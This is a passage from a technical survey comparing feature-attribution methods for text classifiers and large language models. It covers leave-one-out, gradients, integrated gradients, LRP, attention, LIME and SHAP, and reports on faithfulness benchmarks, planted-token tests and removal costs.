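|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, computed as (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, computed as 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Leave-one-out gives 24 each time because setting any factor to zero makes the product zero. Neither leave-one-out nor integrated gradients depends on the order of multiplication. Order also affected the AttnLRP values for two image classifiers that computed the same function in different orders, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.79.

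LRP needs about as many passes through the network as a gradient does. Arras, Puri and colleagues show how to compute both LRP and AttnLRP as a modified form of gradient times input. However, both methods require choosing a rule for each kind of layer, and most rules simplify the network, for example by treating parts of it as constants.

### Attention weights

Attention weights take the least extra computation of any explanation, because a network that uses attention already computes them in its forward pass. They show how much the network draws on each position in the text, but not what information it takes from that position or what later layers do with that information.

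Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention with removal in bidirectional LSTMs trained on classification and question-answering tasks. The average rank correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out values ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets and labels, where 1 means the same order. Gradients correlated better with leave-one-out values, by more than 0.2 on average. For attention, the correlation was about 0.375 higher in simpler networks that processed each word separately and then averaged the results. This is probably because an LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words before applying attention, so attention to one position can draw on evidence from another.

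Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights directly. In a negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but very different weights that emphasised "was" gave practically the same prediction. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for it. But the prediction could have stayed the same partly because the review contained redundant evidence. The experiment also altered the network's computation, while removal alters the text and lets the network compute new weights. The experiment therefore shows that the prediction didn't require the original weights, but not that it didn't require "waste".

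Transformers have many layers of attention, and a method called attention rollout multiplies the weights across layers to trace them back to the input. This still leaves out the content that attention passes on and the layers between the attention layers, as You, Zeng and colleagues point out. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) likewise describes such scores as quick to compute but not a direct measure of how the input affects the output.

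Jevidence learns which attention weights matter by predicting leave-one-out values. Cheng and colleagues compared it with AT2, which learns by predicting how the output changes when random parts of the text are removed. Both methods learn from the results of removal, so their agreement with removal is not independent confirmation.

### When the results agree

The methods need different access and different amounts of computation:

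| Method | What it measures | Access needed | Passes for n words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Change in output without the word | Output only | n + 1 forward |
| Gradient, plain or times input | Slope at the full text | Internals | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope between baseline and text, times the distance | Internals | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward |
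| LRP | Share of the score under chosen rules | Internals, and a rule for each type of layer | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Attention weights | How much the network draws on each position | Internals | 1 forward |

Ancona and colleagues prove that if a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, then gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and leave-one-out all give the same values, provided that inputs are removed by setting them to zero and the baseline is also zero. They also define a test called sensitivity-n, which a method passes if, for every set of n inputs, its values for those inputs add up to the change in output when all n are removed. The methods pass for every n only when the model behaves linearly. Leave-one-out always passes when n is 1, and integrated gradients pass when n is the total number of inputs.

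This happened in one of their experiments, where a very shallow network for film reviews behaved almost like a sum of word weights and all the methods agreed. In a network whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero, the standard form of LRP equals gradient times input. LRP therefore also gives the three synonyms 0 if the classifier is built from ReLUs and the bias's share of the score isn't redistributed to the words.

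For larger networks, agreement with leave-one-out is often poor. You, Zeng and colleagues measured it for BERT classifiers, using the attention mask to remove each token. These are the average correlations, where 0 means no linear relation:

| Method | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
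| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

CP-LRP is an earlier version of LRP that treats attention weights as constants. It agreed better with removal than AttnLRP did, mainly because of changes in the middle and later layers.

A low correlation doesn't show which method is wrong. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients should disagree when evidence is redundant, and text with missing words can confuse the classifier, as You, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. On full reviews, both versions of LRP did better than leave-one-out at ranking words for removal one after another, which suggests that removing single words didn't reveal all the evidence. Still, redundancy alone seems unlikely to explain a correlation of zero. Someone who uses integrated gradients on such a classifier shouldn't expect the top word to be the one whose removal has the largest effect.

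### What a complete explanation can hide

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a method's values can account for the whole output without showing how the model would respond to a change. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. A method is complete if its values add up to the output minus the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone.

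The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range in which the user wants to know the model's behaviour. Second, the possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough to meet this second assumption.

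For example, suppose two models each use a single feature, which is now 1 and has a baseline of 0. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second's rises to 1.5 when the feature is 0.5, then falls, reaching 1 when the feature is 1 and continuing to fall beyond that. Completeness requires the feature's attribution to be 1 in both models, because both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. But a slight increase in the feature raises the first output and lowers the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs of models exist for any two local behaviours a user might want to tell apart.

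They express the result as a test in which a user sees only the feature's attribution value and must decide between two model behaviours. The chances of a correct answer for the least favourable model of each type add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. A positive attribution value therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a value of zero doesn't guarantee that the output would stay the same.

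Such explanations can still be right for a particular trained network, which may be far from the theorem's worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on tables and images, but not on text. SHAP and integrated gradients were still close to random guessing on most tasks. Simpler local methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tables, but were no better than chance on images.

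The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do, isn't enough to answer certain questions. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The theorem does not directly cover word removal, because a word is either present or absent, with no range of nearby values, and removing it sets it to the baseline itself. A similar problem can still arise. Shapley values and integrated gradients assign 1/3 to every word both for the three-synonym classifier and for one that simply adds 1/3 for each synonym, but removing one word leaves the first classifier's output at 1 and lowers the second's to 2/3.

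Several ways of answering such questions remain. For a linear model, the values are enough. For a small enough change in a continuous feature, the plain gradient is reliable. Otherwise, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model repeatedly to find out. To detect whether an output ever changes by at least ε within a range of width δ, when its slope never exceeds L, their test with n random trials succeeds with a probability of at least

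1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n,

and it never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give 92%. For ten features at once, though, the number rises to about 20,000. For the two synonym classifiers, a single call with one word missing is enough.

### Evidence from a missing word

All these methods normally give values only to words in the text, but a classifier can also respond to a word's absence. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) studied this with 10,000 ten-word sentences in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. In the first version of the data, sentences in one class contained "John" and those in the other contained "James". In the second, a random word replaced "James", so the classes differed only in whether "John" was present.

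Researchers trained 200 RoBERTa classifiers that differed only in random settings such as the order of the examples. For each experiment, they selected equally accurate classifiers and explained their predictions with LRP. They then measured how well each classifier's explanation of a sentence correlated with the average of the others. When both classes had a name, the explanations were almost identical and pointed to the name.

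Without "James", the classifiers still labelled every sentence correctly, but explanations for the class without "John" became flatter and their stability fell to around 0.7. On average, the highest values went to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. The correct explanation was that "John" was missing, which LRP could not attribute to any word in the sentence. Random explanations would have had a stability of about 0, so 0.7 could easily be mistaken for a sign that the classifiers had found real evidence in those words.

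Removal doesn't solve the problem. If a sentence doesn't contain "John", deleting words can't add it, so every leave-one-out value should be close to 0 and no flip set exists. The same problem arises for Martens and Provost's default labels.

A bag-of-words model is a partial exception, because its input has a place for every word in the vocabulary. The plain gradient can therefore show that adding "John" would change the score, although gradient times input multiplies that gradient by zero. With integrated gradients, a user could choose the same sentence with "John" in it as the baseline. By completeness, the word that "John" replaced would then receive the whole difference in score. But the user must already suspect "John" to choose this baseline. Otherwise, testing every entry in a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens takes 30,000 model calls for each position.

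## Which methods come out as most faithful in experiments?

Attribution methods can give the same word opposite rankings. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* gives the example of a BERT classifier applied to a film-review sentence containing the name "eastwood". The plain gradient ranked the name as the most important word in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because the size of a gradient doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the label. But a developer checking whether the classifier had learned to rely on actors' names would still not know which method to trust.

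Researchers have compared methods in two main ways. Some remove the top-ranked words and check how the classifier's output changes. Others plant evidence in the data so they know in advance which words a method should find.

### Deleting words until the label changes

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, compared leave-one-out, LIME and the plain gradient on two tasks. One was to tell posts from a Christianity newsgroup from posts in an atheism newsgroup, and the other was to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Nguyen used a logistic regression, which adds up word weights, and a small neural network. The table shows the average share of words that had to go before the label changed, so lower is better:

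| Ranking | Posts, logistic regression | Posts, neural network | Reviews, logistic regression | Reviews, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.2% | 88.8% | 65.9% | 68.4% |
| LIME, 500 versions | 43.9% | 53.3% | 17.5% | 19.7% |
| LIME, 5,000 versions | 19.0% | 25.9% | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| Leave-one-out | 16.0% | 26.6% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Plain gradient | not tested | 22.3% | not tested | 6.4% |

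For the logistic regression, leave-one-out gives the best possible order, so its row shows the best result any method could achieve. LIME came close to that result with 5,000 versions of each text but did much worse with 500, so the number of versions mattered more than the choice between LIME and the other two methods.

Even the best order required removing 16% of the words in a newsgroup post, compared with 4.5% in a film review. Nguyen suggests that a few words such as "terrific" can determine the sentiment of a review, while the evidence for a topic is spread over more words. The share of words removed also depends on the classifier's confidence. For the neural network on film reviews, the two had a rank correlation of about 0.81 under the better methods.

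On the newsgroup posts, the ranking of methods depended on the measure. The gradient needed fewer deletions than leave-one-out to change the neural network's label. But when Nguyen averaged the fall in probability over the first ten deletions, leave-one-out was slightly ahead, at 0.1422 against 0.1418. Leave-one-out seems to have been as good at picking the first few words but worse at ordering the weaker ones. That ordering matters more when the evidence is spread over many words.

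Nguyen also showed the texts to crowd workers with 10 or 20 words highlighted and asked them to guess the neural network's label, whether or not it was correct. With random highlights, they guessed right 52% of the time on reviews and 62% on posts. With leave-one-out the figures were 87% and 74%, and with the gradient they were 85% and 79%. Explanations usually helped people more when deleting fewer of the words they ranked highest changed the label, but the correlation was moderate, and it reversed for one group of newsgroup posts that the network had labelled correctly.

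An explanation can score well on the automatic measure and still confuse readers. For example, the network confidently assigned an email from the atheism newsgroup to Christianity because of words such as "thank", "seminary" and "question". Deleting a few words changed the label, so the explanation scored well. But most of these words mean little to someone who doesn't know how often each newsgroup uses them, and the workers wrongly guessed that the network had chosen "atheism".

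### Attention against gradients

Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights often correlate weakly with leave-one-out values started a long argument. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to how Jain and Wallace had replaced a network's attention weights with different ones. This method treated the weights as independent of the model parameters that compute them, so the trained network might never produce the replacements.

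Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, gave attention an easier test than identifying the important words in a text. They tested whether it identifies the important inputs to the attention layer, which earlier layers have already computed from the words. They set some of the attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and reran the last part of the network. The networks sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of films, products and businesses.

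Removing the item with the most attention nearly always affected the output more than removing a random item. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the label. Serrano and Smith think the evidence was probably spread across each document, since any one of several sentences might show that a question is about sport. They still found the result surprising, because attention in these networks usually covered ten sentences or fewer.

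Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the label changed. Ranking the items by attention was often better than a random order, but ranking them by the gradient was better still. In 10 of 16 networks that processed words in context, the gradient ranking required fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. The test somewhat favours the gradient, because they took it with respect to each attention weight. This gradient estimates the effect of changing that weight, and the test changed those same weights.

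*Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work* (Serrano, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, also reports that networks with recurrent layers kept their original label long after networks that used little or no context had lost it. Recurrent layers pass information along the whole text, so they can apparently copy evidence from one position to many others. The attention layer can then receive redundant evidence even when the text has only one important word.

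### Nine methods on three kinds of network

A broader comparison came from Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They trained convolutional networks, LSTMs and BERT on sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets, five times each with different random starting points. To measure faithfulness, they masked the top 10% of words, then the top 20% and so on, and calculated the area under the curve of the classifier's F1. Lower is better because F1 should fall quickly when the important words go first. These are some of the results for BERT:

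| Ranking | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient, L2 | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |

"L2" is the square root of the sum of a token's squared values, and "mean" is the average of the unsquared values, so positive and negative values partly cancel out.

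Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are the most faithful, and that leave-one-out, LIME and sampled Shapley values are considerably less so. But their results could also be explained by whether a method ignores the sign of a word's score, which shows if the word counts for or against the label. The L2 versions ignore the sign, and in all nine combinations of network and dataset, every one of them did better than leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley sampling, which keep it. Gradient times input with the mean also keeps the sign, and it was about as poor as leave-one-out, although it uses the same gradients as the L2 version. Atanasova and colleagues did not test leave-one-out with its sign removed, so their results cannot show how much of the advantage comes from using gradients and how much from ignoring the sign.

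BERT's results on film reviews, which averaged 835 tokens, are hard to explain. No method clearly did better than a random order, and leave-one-out scored 20 points below it. Removing one word from such a long text changes BERT's output very little, so leave-one-out values could be mostly noise. However, noise alone would give a score close to that of a random order, so it doesn't explain the 20-point gap.

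Nguyen used the same collection of reviews but found leave-one-out practically as good as the gradient. The two papers differ mainly in the classifier and the measure, and they could lead readers to opposite conclusions about whether to use leave-one-out.

For BERT, leave-one-out took about 12 times as much computation as the plain gradient on sentence pairs and about 120 times as much on film reviews. But Atanasova and colleagues could best predict the classifier's confidence from the explanations given by leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley sampling. That is unsurprising, since all three methods are based on changes in the classifier's output.

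### Planting the evidence

Tests that remove words cannot tell whether a method found all the words that mattered, because nobody knows which ones did. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* avoids this problem with a planted-evidence test. The researchers taught classifiers to rely on made-up tokens that did not occur anywhere in the original data:

1. Choose a rule that links the tokens to the label.
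2. Copy some of the training texts at random, insert the tokens at random positions, and set each copy's label by the rule. Add these copies to the original data, which makes it 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first classifier has learned the rule.
5. Apply each attribution method and count how often the planted tokens come out on top.

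They used three rules. In the simplest, a single token decided the label. In the second, that token counted only if another special token was also present. In the third, both tokens appeared in every altered text and their order decided the label. They also put one of the two tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the classifier wouldn't treat any text with a strange token as a special case.

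Step 4 matters most, because a planted token can serve as a known answer only if the classifier uses it. The researchers built test sets in which every text contained the planted evidence. Classifiers trained on the enlarged data labelled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly. Those trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts could have produced the right label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

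The classifiers were BERT models and LSTMs trained on film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments. The table gives the average share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, looking at one word if the rule used one token and at two words if it used two:

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
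| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| LIME, 3,000 versions | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The integrated gradients results here use the baseline that suited each network, which was the mask token for BERT and zeros for the LSTM. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients did no better on BERT than gradient times input.

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. The researchers suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have connections that skip intermediate steps. When there were two tokens to find, a score of about 0.5 usually meant that a method had found only one. On the Wikipedia comments, someone using the gradient to explain the LSTM would have had to read 13 to 26 words down the list, on average, to find both.

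The way the researchers combined the gradient's values mattered as much as the choice of method. For BERT, averaging a token's values instead of taking their L2 norm lowered the score from nearly 1 to about 0.4. This result supports what Atanasova and colleagues found about the two versions of gradient times input, but it comes from a test in which the right answer was known.

LIME was the only removal-based method in the comparison, and the only method that did fairly well on both networks. On Wikipedia comments with one planted token, though, its score for BERT was only 0.67 with 100 altered texts, compared with 0.98 with 1,000. Replacing words with the symbol for an unknown word usually worked better than using the mask token, and deleting them was worse on average. The researchers point out that fine-tuning had exposed BERT to the unknown-word symbol but not to the mask token.

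These tests don't cover redundant evidence. In both two-token rules, neither token means anything without the other, so removing either one destroys the planted evidence. A method could therefore score perfectly on all of these tests and still assign zero to each of three synonyms when any one of them would be enough for the prediction. The researchers also trained each classifier only once, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

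### Different known answers, different winners

Serrano examined a question related to whether a method that finds planted tokens would also find other kinds of evidence. The experiments used three language models with seven billion parameters each, Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo, which predict the next token instead of choosing a label. Serrano compared two methods: the size of the gradient, measured by adding up absolute values, and gradient times input.

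The first test used subject-verb agreement. In "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", the verb is singular because "a niece" is singular, and the nearby plural "senators" is a distraction. A faithful explanation of why the model preferred the singular verb should therefore point to "a niece". Serrano ranked all the tokens before the verb and recorded the position of the first one that was real evidence.

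Such sentences are grammatical but strange, and they were very hard for the models to predict, so Serrano repeated the test with more natural sentences that the models had written. The third test covered a different kind of knowledge, using sentences the models wrote that named a book and its main character. The book's title was the evidence for the character's name.

The figures are the average share of the preceding tokens that one must go through to reach the first piece of evidence, so lower is better:

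| Test | Model | Gradient size | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, strange sentences | Llama 2 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| | Mistral | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| | OLMo | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Grammar, natural sentences | Llama 2 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| | Mistral | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| | OLMo | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Books and characters | Llama 2 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
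| | Mistral | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| | OLMo | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Changing the kind of evidence changed which method was preferable, while making the sentences more natural hardly did. For Llama 2 and Mistral, gradient size was the better choice for grammar, but on the book sentences it was worse than a random order. The book sentences were also longer, but when Serrano analysed the shorter and longer halves separately, gradient size still did no better than a random order in either half.

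The answer is less certain in the book test than in the grammar test, because one of the sentences names the author, Patrick Rothfuss, between the title and the character. His name also narrows down who the character could be, but Serrano counted only the title as evidence, so a method that pointed to "Rothfuss" would have lost marks for a reasonable answer. Even so, the results are a reason not to choose a method for one task because it did well on another. Serrano recommends testing methods on the same kind of evidence that users will look for.

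### Data with nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, used texts that contained no evidence for their labels. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random full stops and commas, and labelled each sequence at random. They then trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer version that represents word positions differently, ten times each on 8,000 such sequences. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance.

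When there is nothing to learn, no position or token should matter more than another. Over many sequences, an unbiased method's top-ranked token should therefore fall in each of the 20 positions equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured how far each method departed from an even spread across positions, and across kinds of token, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (completely different).

The plain gradient had the strongest preference for certain positions in five of the six combinations of classifier and dataset. For BERT it scored 0.39 to 0.53, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for LIME. For ModernBERT with full stops and commas as input, the gradient scored 0.66 and pointed overwhelmingly to the first position. On average, ModernBERT's explanations had weaker position preferences than BERT's on two of the three datasets, but stronger preferences for particular tokens on all three.

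Kamp and colleagues attribute much of this to the methods, because different methods gave different results for the same classifier. But a classifier that has learned nothing useful can still be more sensitive to some positions than to others. If ModernBERT's output reacts most strongly to changes in the first token, a gradient method that highlights that token is correct. The experiment shows that methods systematically highlight some positions more than others in such data, but an uneven spread doesn't by itself show that an explanation is unfaithful.

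The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores did not show the gradient's preferences. Both were close to zero for every method, because the output hardly changed whatever Kamp and colleagues removed. Near-zero values on both scores are still a useful warning that the classifier may not be using the text at all.

In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues gave the classifiers plenty of evidence. They joined three sentences into one text, and either all three contained a causal expression such as "because" or none did. The classifiers had to say which, and their F1 was above 0.98. Each group of three sentences appeared in all six orders, so the strongest sentence came first, second and last equally often. Yet the top-ranked word in BERT's explanations was in the last sentence more often than an even spread would predict, especially when the text contained no causal expression. ModernBERT had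 less of this preference overall. On its causal texts, LIME's departure from an even spread was 0.01, compared with 0.11 for a version of SHAP.

Any one of the three causal sentences would probably have been enough for the label, so the evidence was redundant. The experiment shows which of the three a method tends to rank first, but not whether it detects all three.

### Keeping the same amount of text

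The most recent comparison, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026), corrects a flaw in a measure related to soft erasure. The measure is a version for language models that keeps or removes whole words at random, using their importance values as the probabilities. In the sufficiency test, a method that gives high values to many words therefore keeps more of the text and scores better, even if it ranks them poorly.

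In an experiment with Llama on film reviews, random importance values kept 80 words on average, while most gradient-based methods kept about 20. The random values scored 0.132 for sufficiency, and the best established method scored only 0.089.

Their correction raises every importance value s_i to the same power α, chosen so that

(1/m) · Σ s_i^α = π,

where m is the number of words and π is the share of words that every method may keep on average. Because the power is the same for all the words in a text, their order doesn't change. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results as the area under the curve. This also closes the loophole that let an explanation get a perfect score by giving every word the highest importance.

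One study tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on three classification tasks and two text-generation tasks. With the correction, random values had the lowest average sufficiency score on both models, as one would hope. No method was clearly the best, and only gradient times input was among the top three for both models.

The comprehensiveness results were less reassuring. On short film-review sentences, random values scored higher than all seven established methods on both models. These included attention, integrated gradients and Value Zeroing, which is close to leave-one-out because it measures the effect of zeroing a token's internal representation. On full reviews, some methods beat random values and others did worse. Huang and Chan also report that the methods tended to beat random values only when π was above about 0.5. They are unsure whether this is because the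 models need a lot of context to do the task at all or because the methods rank the top words in the wrong order.

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention and had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model, its lead depended on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores were several times higher than elsewhere because the measure has no upper limit. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM would average 0.55, slightly behind attention and Value Zeroing at 0.57.

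### Choosing a method

For short texts, someone who can only send inputs to a classifier can start with leave-one-out. LIME takes far more calls to the classifier, but it reliably found planted tokens on two very different networks. It needs at least about 1,000 versions of each text, so comparisons that use only 100 or 500 probably underrate it.

The L2 norm is a good first choice for a BERT classifier whose gradients are available, because it found almost every planted token. Removing the top words afterwards shows whether they count for or against the label. A high value for the first word of a text is especially suspect. The LSTM results show that this advice may be wrong for other kinds of network. A developer who can train a copy of the classifier can find out which method works by planting a few tokens in its training data, ideally ones that resemble the evidence the developer cares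 about.

Long documents are harder for every method. In Atanasova and colleagues' tests, no method clearly beat a random order for BERT on long reviews. Even the L2 norm missed some planted tokens in long texts when the rule depended on two tokens. It is more practical to remove whole sentences or passages than single words, and to remove many of them at random if the evidence may appear more than once.

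To test whether a method handles redundant evidence, a developer could plant two tokens, either of which is enough for the label, and check whether the method finds both when they appear in the same text. Until someone has run this test on the classifier, it is safer to remove the top-ranked words together, explain the remaining text, and repeat until the label changes.

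## How well does removal explain classifiers built on large language models?

Developers can turn a large language model into a classifier by fine-tuning an open model on labelled texts. This produces a classifier much like the BERT models in earlier sections, with scores and gradients they can read. They can instead send each text to a company's hosted model with a prompt such as "Is this review positive or negative?" The hosted model often returns only words, which rules out gradient and attention methods. Developers can still remove words from the text, but each removal reveals less and takes more computation.

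### When only the label comes back

With only labels, we can see whether removing a word changes the label but nothing finer, so all three single removals from "warm, funny, moving" would look the same. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a version of comprehensiveness that works with labels alone. It removes the k top-ranked words, records 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't, and averages over different values of k. If we remove one, two and then three words from the review, a ranking that starts with "warm" and "funny" scores (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67, while one that starts with "moving" scores 0.33. The matching version of sufficiency keeps only the top k words and counts how often the label changes.

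Language models usually pick their answers partly at random, so the same prompt can return different labels. Asking many times and counting the answers gives an estimate of the probability. Suppose the true probability is p₁ for the full text and p₂ after a removal. For the difference to be twice its standard error, each version needs about

m = 4 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers. If a language model labelled the review with the probabilities in the first section, detecting the effect of "warm" would take about 56 answers per version. In the document with forty equally weighted words, each removal lowers the probability by only 0.005, so m is about 17,000, and testing all forty words would take nearly 700,000 calls. Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it gives its most probable answer, avoids most of the randomness but also hides every change that doesn't flip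 the label.

Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) describes an earlier attempt to do this with ChatGPT. The confidence figures were poorly calibrated, and the model tended not to choose between "positive" and "negative" when important words were missing.

### Long inputs

Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* that SHAP and LIME need 100 to 1,000 calls to explain one decision, which they consider too expensive for a large language model. For leave-one-out, doubling a document's length roughly quadruples the computation, because there are twice as many passages to remove and each call processes about twice as much text.

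Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, reduce this computation for language models that answer questions about a text. They combine several shortcuts to approximate each passage's leave-one-out value, measured as the fall in the answer's log-probability:

- **Caching.** Most language models process text from left to right, so removing the fiftieth sentence doesn't affect the computation for the first 49. Storing and reusing that work saves about half the computation in theory and made the method 1.6 times as fast in practice.
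- **Groups first.** The method removes whole paragraphs, keeps only those with the largest effects, and then removes single sentences from this shortened text.
- **Smaller models.** A small model from the same family estimates how likely the large model's answer is with each passage removed. It can supply the final values or just choose which passages the large model should test.

For a text of ten paragraphs with five sentences each, ordinary leave-one-out over sentences takes 51 passes through the model. Testing paragraphs first, keeping the top two, and then testing their sentences takes 11 passes over the full text and 11 over a text one-fifth as long, or about as much work as 13 full passes.

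The combined shortcuts were sometimes more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the values from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model. With one billion parameters, the correlation was still 0.88.

Testing groups of sentences first assumes that the sentences' effects add up. Liu and colleagues checked this on the same questions and found a correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's value and the sum of its sentences' values. The correlation could be weaker in documents that contain repeated information. If two paragraphs contain the only two copies of a fact, removing either changes little, so the method may discard both. If it discards only one, the other then appears essential. AttriBoT also needs the probability of a given answer, which many closed interfaces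 don't provide.

### When the model already knows the answer

A large language model may have a fact stored in its weights that also appears in the text, and removing words from the text doesn't remove the fact from the weights. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a question about pandas, a programming library. A passage in the prompt correctly states that a certain command works in version 1 of the library. If the model learned this in training, removing the passage hardly affects its answer, so the passage gets a low value even though it supports the answer.

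One study compared four attribution methods, including AttriBoT and ContextCite, on a language model before and after fine-tuning. It used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages of background. Three passages came from documents later used to fine-tune the model, and three from documents kept out of that training. Agreement between the rankings from before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale that gives most weight to the top places and where 1 means the same ranking. For the three methods that measure changes in the answer's probability, the attribution values tended to fall after fine-tuning.

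Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should rank a passage the same whether or not the model already knows its contents. Whether it should depends on what the explanation is for. If the model's answer no longer depends on the passage because the model already knows its contents, a value near zero is faithful. But a system that deleted the passage because of that value would remove something a user needs to check the answer.

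They also tested whether the values could be used to tell if a passage's information came from the prompt or from the weights. The best result was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. But the test used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any passages. Removing a passage might therefore change very little, whichever source its information came from, so removal had almost no chance of distinguishing the two sources in this test.

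Their data also contain ordinary redundancy. They measured how much of the benefit of having all six passages remained when the model saw only the top-ranked ones, and how much was lost when those were removed. This is the same calculation as Zhao and Aletras's normalised scores, with accuracy in place of probability. For Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning, keeping only the three passages ranked highest by the TracLLM method preserved the entire benefit, but removing them lost only 44% of it. The other three passages could evidently supply much of the same information. Removing the whole document, as Cheng and colleagues did, helps to distinguish such redundancy from the model's prior knowledge.

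### Redacting the words a model names

A language model can also explain its own label, which takes only one more prompt, and removal can test whether the explanation is right. Madsen and colleagues did this in 2024 with models that are now several generations old:

1. Ask the model to classify a text.
2. Ask it to list the most important words, so that nobody could determine the label without them.
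3. Replace those words with the marker "REDACTED".
4. Start a new session, show the redacted text and ask for the label again, with "unknown" as one of the options.

The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the text. The test uses a new session because the earlier conversation might lead the model to repeat the expected answer. The classification prompt also says that words may be redacted. This is an advantage over ordinary classifiers, which can't be told what a gap means. Adding this instruction hardly changed the accuracy on complete texts.

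The results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 identified the necessary words fairly reliably for sentence pairs and for simple questions about where someone was, but not for film reviews. Mistral, with seven billion parameters, did far better than the other models on film reviews. When Madsen and colleagues instead had the models rewrite a text to change its label, Llama 2 did well only on the reviews. Rewording the prompts made little difference.

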